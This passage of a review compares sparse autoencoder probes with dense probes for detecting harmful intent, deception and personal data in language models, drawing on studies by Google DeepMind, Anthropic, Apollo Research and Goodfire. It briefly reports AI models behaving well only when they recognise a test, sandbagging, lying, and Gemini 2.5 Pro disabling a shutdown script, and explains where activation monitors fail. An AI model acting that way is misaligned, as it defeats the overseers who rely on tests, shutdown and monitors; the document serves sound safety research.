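The dense probe scored so high that even a perfect SAE probe could have raised the OOD AUROC by only about 0.001. This test therefore could not have confirmed that sparse probes generalise better, only that they generalise about as well. A harder task, with noisier labels or fewer examples, would have given the SAE probe room to outperform the dense probe.

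The gap still shows that the activations contained a signal that the SAE probes did not fully use. In an exchange that Marks copied into the post's comments, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable. He took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

A near-perfect AUROC also doesn't prove that the dense probe is ready to monitor real traffic. If half of the 3,850 OOD prompts were harmless, 1,925 prompts could have triggered a false alarm. Even if none did, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.16% (at 95% confidence), or about 1,600 false alarms a day on the million daily requests in the earlier example.

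The experiment also covered only one concept in one model. Smith and colleagues said they could not confidently extrapolate from it to all out-of-distribution settings. In hindsight, they were also unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task. Finding out whether the result holds more widely requires comparisons across many concepts, such as the one by Kantamneni and colleagues.

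A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues objected that the benchmark labels reflect people's idea of harmful intent, and a probe is trained to match those labels. The model may use a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that had found the model's own concept would then score lower than the probe because that concept differs from the labels. The commenter suggested testing instead whether a latent can predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

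This is a good objection if the aim is to understand the model. It matters less to an auditor who wants to detect a known harm, because the auditor's definition of that harm is the one that counts. It also doesn't explain why the probes on reconstructions did worse, since they were dense and learned from the same labels as the best-performing probe.

SAE reconstruction loses information, so a probe trained on SAE features cannot fit the training data better than a dense probe. The commenter also thought this loss made the comparison unfair from the start. But an SAE that happened to discard spurious patterns could still have improved performance on new data, which is roughly what the team had hoped for.

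### What the team stopped doing

Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving lower priority, for the time being, to "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs. They kept using SAEs and expected them to remain helpful for exploring strange failures in models and finding faults in datasets. They said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main defects of SAEs.

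The team has still been involved in some SAE work since then. McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, and Smith and Nanda jointly supervised another project that used SAEs.

Smith and colleagues recommended that researchers who wanted to continue working on SAEs spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out why SAEs do badly at practical tasks. They also saw value in making SAEs much cheaper to train, even if quality fell somewhat. They were encouraged by the Matryoshka SAE, which makes a fairly small change to the training loss and seemed to reduce absorption substantially.

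The harmful-intent test would not have been enough to change the team's direction by itself. In the exchange with Marks, Nanda gave a longer list of reasons:

- SAEs had failed at several practical tasks, including other kinds of difficult probing and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model).
- Researchers kept finding defects, such as absorption, missing concepts, and latents that often fail to fire when their concept is present.
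- The few successes seemed niche or contrived, or were in discovery.

Nanda added that the team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. The announcement also cited work by other groups, including the probing comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues and negative results by Farrell and colleagues on unlearning and by Wu and colleagues on steering. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one.

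Some of this evidence is now disputed. Wu and colleagues reported in their AxBench benchmark paper that even simple methods steer models better than SAEs do. According to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page on Stanford University's website, a reply has since appeared, titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. The case for the decision would be weaker without the steering result, but the defects on Nanda's list would remain.

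Nanda mainly argued that the field had put a great deal of work into SAEs and that a real breakthrough should have produced clear successes by then. His argument is about how researchers should spend their time, so it has less bearing on an auditor who can download a finished SAE for free.

### The turn to simpler methods

Around the time of the decision, Google DeepMind was also forming an applied interpretability group to use model internals to make its products safer. Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes" on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and called the technique simple and boring but effective. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious hope, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI models are thinking, was "probably dead".

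In its December 2025 strategy post, the team turned these views into a general approach. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and should show progress on that problem. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops more complicated ones only when those fail.

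Google DeepMind gave the example of Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations for two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference vector while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this vector, although the team would have expected them to be good at isolating such an abstract concept.

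Another example needed no access to the model's internals. The team had seen Gemini 2.5 Pro disable a script that would have shut it down partway through a series of maths problems, a possible sign of self-preservation. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

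The team still called SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but recommended building a dataset once there is something definite to study. Nanda (2025) likewise wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than probes and steering when the researcher already knows the concept. In a companion to the strategy post, Google DeepMind listed probes as a way to monitor for misbehaviour with little compute, and SAEs as one of several ways to generate hypotheses.

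The team also acknowledged in a footnote that a study on detecting personal data gave some support to its prediction about sparse probes. SAE probes seemed to do better than dense ones in that study, except when the data were only in English.

Some researchers object to the new approach itself. A commenter on the strategy post argued that important scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The team conceded that this might be true and that its members disagreed about how much of such work to do, but replied that curiosity-driven research already attracts more than enough people.

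### Looking for surprises without SAEs

By 2026, members of the team were also testing whether simpler methods could replace SAEs in discovery, the task that the strategy post had left to SAEs. One form of discovery is model diffing, the search for differences between two models, such as an old and a new version. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), which Nanda co-wrote, compared an SAE method with one in which a language model describes the differences in words. After some improvements, the language model method did about as well as the SAE method.

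Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, from June 2026, describes an even simpler tool. The agent is a language model that writes its own prompts, sends them to two models and compares the replies. It has at most ten rounds to find a consistent difference and check it, and it never sees the models' activations or private reasoning. The researchers ran it 50 times on each pair of models. It found, among other differences, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide-prevention helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

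To test the agent on known differences, the researchers gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only under certain conditions, such as replying in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. The agent often worked out all or part of the rule, though it was better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. With subtler changes, such as making answers 10% longer, it almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only one model.

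The agent failed on a model organism, a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. It reported shorter answers and less formatting, which seemed to be real differences, but never the assumption about gender. The team attributed the failure to the model organism's training, which had changed much more than the intended behaviour. But the same failure could happen in a real audit, because a new version of a model usually differs from the old one in many harmless ways that could hide a dangerous difference.

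The team, now called Language Model Interpretability, published five posts that month in Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. The posts cover model diffing, models' awareness of being tested, and the effects of fine-tuning, and none mentions SAEs in its title.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. But Lindsey expects black-box methods to become less reliable because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and so sees a more urgent need for tools that read activations.

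## A comparison across many datasets, and on deception

When Smith and colleagues tested probes on harmful requests, the dense probe scored so close to 1.0 that SAE probes could hardly have beaten it. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets and made the tasks harder, because they expected SAE probes to help most where a dense probe is difficult to train.

### The datasets and the probes

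Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are about facts, such as whether a historical figure was a politician or whether a place is in Manhattan. Others are about the text itself, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a chatbot wrote a passage, or whether the text contains the phrase "living room". A few datasets, such as those on hate speech and toxic messages, cover harms that an auditor might look for, but most do not.

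The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and three Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The researchers read activations at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best, and only at the last token of each text. For each SAE they trained one probe on 16 latents and another on 128, which made six SAE probes per dataset. They repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another published suite.

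The SAE probes were compared with five classifiers trained on raw activations. Logistic regression, the ordinary linear probe, was most often the best of the five. The others were logistic regression on the activations' principal components (the directions along which they vary most), nearest neighbours (which predicts from the labels of the most similar training texts), XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network.

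With 1,024 clean and balanced training examples, the researchers expected SAE probes to lose, because an SAE discards some information. They then made training harder in three ways and testing harder in one:

- **Few labels:** they trained on as few as 2 examples.
- **Class imbalance:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
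- **Shifted data:** for eight of the datasets, they tested on 300 texts of a different kind, such as translations.

### Choosing a probe before seeing the test

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other five methods. In their "quiver of arrows" test, they picked the baseline with the highest validation score for each dataset and recorded its test score. Then they added the SAE probes to the set, picked again by validation score, and checked whether the test score had gone up.

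An invented example shows why they didn't simply compare the best SAE probe with the best baseline on the test data:

| Probe | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best baseline | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| SAE with 1 million latents | 0.77 | 0.83 |

An auditor has to choose a probe before seeing the test scores and would pick the SAE with 131,000 latents, which lowers the test score from 0.80 to 0.77. A researcher who looked at the test scores first would pick the largest SAE and report that SAEs beat the baseline by 0.03. Even if all four probes were equally good and differed only by luck, one of the three SAE probes would have the top test score on three out of four datasets. With six SAE probes and one baseline, an SAE probe would have the top score on six out of seven.

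The method needs validation data that resemble the test data. The two differ when labels are noisy or the data are shifted, so in those cases the researchers compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe chosen in advance.

| Condition | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 clean, balanced examples | With and without SAE probes | Validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of 113 datasets; the average test score fell slightly |
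| Few labels | With and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any training size |
| Class imbalance | With and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful average gain at any noise level |
| Shifted data | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probes often did worse |

In the harder conditions, the researchers selected SAE probes by validation score on up to 40 datasets, so the probes had an opportunity to improve the results. With very few examples, this was mostly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. They acknowledged that adding six probes at once could also put SAEs at a disadvantage, since each one could score well on validation by luck. But SAE probes also did worse on average than the baselines in a direct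 comparison.

The harmful-request test left open whether sparse probes transfer badly because they use spurious latents or because good latents fail on new data. The results on shifted data help answer this. One latent detected "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. The researchers also asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, then removed those that seemed spurious. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but failed on a third. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so spurious latents were probably not the main problem on these tasks.

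The shifted-data test used an SAE that already had published descriptions. An SAE with more active latents might have done somewhat better, since probes built on such SAEs generally performed better in this study.

### Three advantages that shrank

SAE probes looked useful for finding spurious correlations. On a dataset of human and chatbot writing, a single latent had an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The chatbot's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same correlation using a dense probe, which scored punctuation highest when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

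Subhash and Josh, the two lead authors, wrote in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that the SAE still made the work easier. The tools for browsing latents already existed, and they thought the dense probe might miss a spurious pattern that was only the second or third most important. However, descriptions of latents can also mislead. One latent separated four datasets almost perfectly, apparently by text length, but its description was about mathematical and programming notation.

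The second apparent advantage was in spotting bad labels. CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, labels "He will can go" as grammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text fired on this sentence and on many others labelled grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. An ordinary dense probe also picked out mislabelled sentences, including some of the same ones.

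Here the latent kept part of its advantage over the dense probe. It was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the language models disagreed with CoLA, but about equally accurate over all the sentences, so it must have done worse on those with correct labels. The 25% may also be too high. The lead authors wrote in their first post on the project that the models' verdicts depended on the prompt, and the one they used told the models to check punctuation as well as grammar.

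The third advantage came from pooling. An Anthropic study, covered in the next section, had reported that SAE probes did slightly better than dense ones when they used every token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this by taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the dense probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a probe with attention pooling to the baselines, the share fell to 8.7%. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets for which the paper lists scores.

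Averaging the listed scores gives a less favourable picture of the pooled SAE probe than its win rate does:

| Probe | Average AUROC on 46 datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.934 |
| SAE probe, last token | 0.919 |
| SAE probe, highest value over all tokens | 0.924 |
| Attention probe on raw activations | 0.940 |

The pooled SAE probe won on about a fifth of the datasets but did worse on average than logistic regression on one token. On the Manhattan dataset, it scored 0.805 against 0.780 for logistic regression, and the attention probe reached 0.872. On a dataset about everyday physical reasoning, it scored 0.790 against 0.885.

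### From a positive report to a negative one

The lead authors at first reported favorable results for SAE probes, in a post signed Subhash and Josh that covered just over 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of cases across datasets and training sizes, and in 35% of cases with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they beat the baselines on more than 40% of datasets, and with more noise, on more than 60%.

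SAE probes won 27% of the time, which helps an auditor only if they can tell in advance which cases those are. The authors had noticed that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when labels were scarce. When they switched to choosing between methods by validation score, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that some of their earlier wins were probably luck. They also nearly doubled the number of datasets, changed which SAEs they used and built stronger baselines, so it is unclear how much each change contributed, especially to the reversal under label noise.

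A commenter on the follow-up post doubted that even an ideal SAE would win such a test. The researchers used the same layer for every dataset, and the model may not represent some of the concepts in a simple form at that layer. A dense probe can still combine many weak clues, while a sparse probe is limited to a few latents. Someone who replied conceded that trying several layers might favour SAEs somewhat, but expected little difference.

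*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic activations built from known concepts, so every concept has a direction. Logistic regression reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positives caught, and 1 is perfect. The best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. Concepts missing from the model can't explain that gap, though the probes had the advantage of learning each concept from labels.

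Newer SAE designs have not clearly closed the gap either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting lies

Deception matters more to a safety audit than most of these 113 questions, and it is harder to label, because a false statement can be a mistake rather than a lie. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared several kinds of deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B, including logistic regression, the difference between average activations, and probes on SAE latents.

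To train the probe, Apollo's researchers told the model to be either honest or deceptive, then wrote the same true statement as its response in both cases, cut off before the end. They trained the probe only on activations from that unfinished statement, so it couldn't rely on the word "deceptive" in the instructions. Any difference in the activations had to come from how the instruction had changed the model's processing, which the researchers hoped would reflect an intention to deceive.

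Apollo's researchers then tested the probes on quite different cases, including a simulated trader that hides its insider trading and a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). Another set, Roleplaying, has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reuses Apollo's design. In its tests, logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated conversations, but the methods were about equally good at separating deceptive replies from honest ones.

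An auditor needs a probe that can distinguish deceptive replies both from unrelated text and from honest replies in the same situations. Most traffic has nothing to do with deception, so a probe that mistook it for lying would raise far too many false alarms. But a probe could separate deceptive replies from unrelated text just by recognising situations in which lying is tempting, and only testing it on honest replies in those situations would reveal this.

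*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for the dense probe. With 3,250 labelled examples, a lie-detection probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.903 for one on SAE latents. The dense probe misranked about 7 in 1,000 random pairs of truthful and deceptive examples, and the SAE probe about 97. The researchers expected latents relevant to deception to help when labels were scarce, but the dense probe was still much better with 300 examples.

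These scores come from test examples of the same kind as the training data. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset from the lie-detector paper, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. They used Gemma 2 27B and compared its raw activations with the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression on each:

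| What the model lies about | Raw activations | SAE latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The two inputs score about the same, mainly because both probes do little better than guessing, or worse. On the last kind of lie, a logistic probe on another model, Mistral Small 3.1, scored about 0.14, meaning it ranked the honest reply as more deceptive in about 86% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. The probe might also have been reacting to hazardous content, which an honest reply is more likely to contain.

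The activations often contained the information needed to detect deception. Probes trained on part of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive, reached 0.92 on lies about the model itself and 0.79 on hazardous knowledge. Making the training data more varied by mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best option. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites other recent work suggesting that models represent different forms of deception differently, and concludes that a universal detector may need both richer data and more flexible probes.

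Reading individual latents has also had mixed results. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), latents failed to detect lying in a game but showed some clear patterns in an insider-trading scenario. However, the researchers sorted the trading replies by whether the model made a trade, found a trade but didn't make it, or refused, and these are easier to tell apart than a lie and the truth.

### Finding the part of a deception probe that transfers

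In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe fails on new lies because it uses the wrong directions. They trained a dense probe on Apollo's Roleplaying data with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three of Apollo's other datasets. It reached an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on sandbagging.

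The researchers then projected each activation onto the top 100 principal components of the Roleplaying data. They used labels from the new sets to search for the components that helped a Roleplaying probe transfer best. Between 8 and 15 components were enough on average. With those components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on sandbagging, although the probe's weights still came only from Roleplaying.

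An auditor facing an unknown kind of lie wouldn't have those labels. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the texts at the two extremes of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating in both of two runs. This raised the AUROC on Insider Trading Report from 0.706 to 0.881, which is 78% of the possible gain from the search. On sandbagging, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, or 25% of the possible gain. Choosing the 19 components with the most variation did much worse on both sets.

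This is close to the original hope for SAE probes, that a classifier restricted to a few readable directions would ignore quirks of the training data. But these directions came from a standard calculation on the probe's own training data, so no SAE had to be trained. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one model, one training set and only two informative tests. A probe with an AUROC of 0.662 on sandbagging would also be of little use in an audit. A later section covers what happened when auditors used deception probes to look for hidden underperformance.

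### New combinations of familiar concepts

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that dense probes and SAEs both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. They reason that the concepts' directions overlap under superposition, so a rule that is linear in the concepts may not be linear in the activations.

A made-up case with three concepts in two dimensions shows the problem. Let deception have the direction (1, 0), role play (0, 1) and finance (−0.8, −0.6). In the training data, every lie occurs in role play and every honest text is role play about finance. A lie has the activation (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and an honest text has (0, 1) + (−0.8, −0.6) = (−0.8, 0.4). The line midway between them gives this probe:

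score = 3x + y − 1

Lies score 3 and honest texts score −3, so the probe classifies every training text correctly. A lie about finance without role play has the activation (1, 0) + (−0.8, −0.6) = (0.2, −0.6). Its score is 0.6 − 0.6 − 1 = −1, so the probe wrongly classifies it as honest.

The information is still in the activation. If concepts can't have negative amounts and at most two occur at once, deception plus finance is the only combination that produces (0.2, −0.6). A weighted sum can't find that combination because it can't work out which concepts are present. By the paper's estimate, recovering 100 active concepts out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions. The estimate leaves out constant factors and concerns recovering every concept, so a linear probe for one well-separated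 concept may still work.

An SAE is nonlinear, but its encoder is a fixed formula fitted to the combinations in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose going back to sparse coding, an older technique that solves a new problem for each activation y:

minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

W is the dictionary of concept directions, and h lists how much of each concept is present. The penalty works as it does in an SAE, but an algorithm improves h step by step instead of computing it in one pass. In synthetic tests where the method was given the true dictionary, it reached about 97% accuracy on unseen combinations of concepts, even with 10,000 concepts.

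The good results depended on having the true dictionary. When the researchers kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with the step-by-step method, the results barely improved, because many of the learned directions were wrong. When they also used sparse coding to learn the dictionary, the method beat a linear probe on new combinations of up to 500 concepts, with 92% accuracy against 83%. With thousands of concepts, however, it also learned poor directions and did worse than the probe. The remedy therefore requires a better way to learn large dictionaries, which nobody has yet found.

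On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79% accuracy over eight text-classification datasets, against 95.62% for a linear probe and 94.63% for an SAE. None of these datasets tests new combinations, and the researchers knew of no public benchmark that does so for natural text. Sparse coding also takes more computation. For an SAE-sized dictionary of 131,072 directions on Gemma 2 9B, each step could take up to about 1.9 billion operations per token, so ten steps would roughly match the model's own computation. Unless the advantage on new combinations also holds in real models, the extra computation would give an auditor a gain of 0.17 percentage points over a linear probe.

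## Bioweapons and personal data: cases more favourable to sparse autoencoders

Some studies have found that classifiers built on SAE latents match or beat those built on raw activations. The two best-known cases are an early Anthropic study of prompts about biological weapons and a filter for personal data that the Japanese technology company Rakuten uses.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

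In October 2024, five months before Google DeepMind's decision, Anthropic's interpretability team published a first test of SAE probes, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues asked readers to treat the results like something a colleague shares at a lab meeting, not a mature paper. The work also predates the classifiers Anthropic deployed, which the next section covers.

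The team trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. It used the middle layers of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, for which it had an SAE with 1 million latents. All the training prompts were synthetic. The test data consisted of several synthetic sets and one set written by people.

Three choices made a large difference to the results:

- **Chat formatting:** if the language model had learned from chats with "Human" and "Assistant" tags, the texts for the SAE and the classifier needed the same tags.
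- **Extra biology data:** including more biology text in the SAE's training data improved the results on every set except the human-written one.
- **Pooling:** taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt worked better on the synthetic sets than using only the last token. On the human-written prompts, the last token worked better.

With maximum pooling, latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic prompts. On the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team suspected that maximum pooling overfits to synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

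The SAE probe had its largest advantage over the raw probe on a synthetic set that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On this set, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw probe 0.90. In another example, a student asked about the after-effects of pneumonia. The raw probe's classification changed when the question was written in text-message shorthand, but the SAE probe still classified it as harmless.

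Bricken and colleagues concluded that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable where accuracy matters most. The human-written prompts are probably the most relevant test for an audit, and latents did worse than raw activations on them.

### What the SAE left behind

The team also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding this classifier's output to the SAE probe closed the gap in cases where latents had done worse. More surprisingly, the residual alone classified about as well as the latents or the raw activations, although one would expect it to lack the concepts the SAE recognised.

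The team suggested shrinkage as the explanation but didn't test it. The penalty on active latents makes their values too small, so a little of each concept stays in the residual. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of a "dangerous pathogen" direction of length 1, and the penalty weight λ is 1. A latent with value z then adds (3 − z)² + z to the loss, which is lowest at z = 2.5, leaving 0.5 units in the residual. A linear classifier can distinguish 0.5 from 0 as well as 3 from 0 by using a weight six times as large, provided the rest of the residual doesn't obscure the difference.

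The SAE may also have missed part of the signal. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured how clearly a published probe's scores separated the classes, known as its margin. The margin fell from 3.84 on raw activations to 1.00 on the SAE's reconstruction, so 74% of it came from what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Repeating Anthropic's test with an SAE that keeps only the K largest values, and so needs no penalty on size, would help show how much of the effect is due to shrinkage.

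### A latent for academic formatting

To see what their SAE probe had learned, the Anthropic researchers read the texts that activated its most important latents. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, such as word limits and italics. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless.

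When the researchers removed this latent and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but stayed about the same on the human-written prompts. This suggests that several synthetic sets shared a spurious correlation. The flaw affected both the SAE probe and the raw probe.

The SAE helped people find the problem but didn't protect the classifier from it, as with Google DeepMind's question-mark latent. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that latents were also susceptible to shortcuts in the training data of classifiers for malicious prompts.

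### Why maximum pooling suits latents

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI also found an advantage for latents with maximum pooling, using GPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 latents. SAE probes beat raw probes on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. With few labels, the SAE probes did worse at judging whether film reviews were positive, probably because the last token already held most of that signal.

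Maximum pooling improved probes on latents but worsened probes on raw activations. The researchers took the highest value of each number across all tokens and then applied the probe. In raw activations, this can combine numbers from unrelated tokens. Suppose the probe's score is x₁ − x₂. A harmful token with activation (2, 0) scores 2. If the text also has a harmless token with activation (0, 3), pooling produces (2, 3), which scores −1. A latent for the harm might be 2 on the harmful token and 0 on the harmless one, and pooling would keep the 2.

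A dense probe can avoid this by scoring each token and then taking the highest score, which is also 2 here. Tillman and Mossing tried the last token, the maximum and an average of the raw activations, but not this method. Kantamneni and colleagues found that attention probes are also a strong rival. At least part of the latents' advantage therefore seems to come from weak pooling of the raw activations.

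Tillman and Mossing also tested "prompted probing", in which they asked the model a question about a passage, such as whether it contained violence, and then probed the last token of the question. This generally needed the fewest labels and transferred well to new data. However, the model has to process the passage again, so they recommended SAE probes when computation is limited at the time of use but resources are available to train an SAE.

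Pooling matters again when an agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page and acts on it hundreds of tokens later. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, designed latents that carry over part of their previous value:

new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × current activation

Training sets λ separately for each latent, up to 0.999. At 0.999, a latent keeps about 70% of its state after 350 tokens even if it never fires again. A probe on standard latents detected injected instructions well where they appeared, but its accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. Slow latents, which have a high λ, kept a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later. A simpler monitor could record the highest score from an ordinary probe, so the new design would also need to outperform that method.

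### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent before processing them further. It built a filter for this with Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire described the work in October 2025 in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* and uses the project to advertise its Ember platform in *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

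The filter runs each message through a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, and classifies every token from its layer 12 activations. The SAE has 32,768 latents and was trained on English and Japanese web text. Encoding a token takes about 268 million operations, less than 2% of the roughly 16 billion in a full pass through the model.

An auditor could use the same arrangement when the audited model has no public SAE. However, a separate model can only evaluate the text it is given, so it can't show, for instance, that the audited model is withholding information.

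Goodfire trained the classifiers only on synthetic messages, to avoid using customers' personal data, and tested them on real ones. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data. The SAE probes caught more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real messages.

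Goodfire tried several classifiers and kept the best for each input. These were a random forest (a majority vote of many decision trees) for latents and XGBoost for raw activations, so the probes in this comparison were not linear. Both methods use decision trees, which test one number at a time. This probably suits latents better than raw dimensions, which mix many concepts. Bricken and colleagues also found that decision trees worked better on latents than on raw activations, though logistic regression beat both.

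DeBERTa, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, caught about as much as the SAE probes when a prediction had to mark exactly the right tokens, and more when marking half of them was enough. Goodfire acknowledged that fine-tuning is sometimes the better choice, but pointed out that a company already running a second model can add more probes at almost no extra cost.

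The filter was also 10 times cheaper than prompting GPT-5 Mini to find the data with comparable accuracy, and 500 times cheaper than prompting Claude Opus 4.1. (Goodfire advertises 15 to 500 times.) When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B itself to do the task, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. These figures mainly support probes in general, since a probe on raw activations would save about as much.

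### Why Goodfire's result differed

The Goodfire researchers were surprised that latents won, and suggested four reasons:

- The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier studies.
- Their SAE had only 8 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, where earlier work mostly used 32 times. They expected larger dictionaries to split concepts into narrower latents, which might transfer worse.
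- They classified single tokens, while earlier studies classified whole texts.
- Much of their data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

The last reason has some support, because the SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data when the test messages resembled the training data. The evidence on dictionary size is less clear. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) found that an SAE with 262,000 latents did worse at detecting spam than one with 16,000. But the larger SAE also had fewer active latents per token, which could explain the difference. In Goodfire's Japanese-only test, latents performed better even with a dictionary 32 times the size of the activation.

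Goodfire also found that SAE probes were generally more robust to wrong labels, even in English, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average gain across their datasets. The advantage may not extend to other projects. According to the notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire employees, latents sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data.

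### Results from 2026

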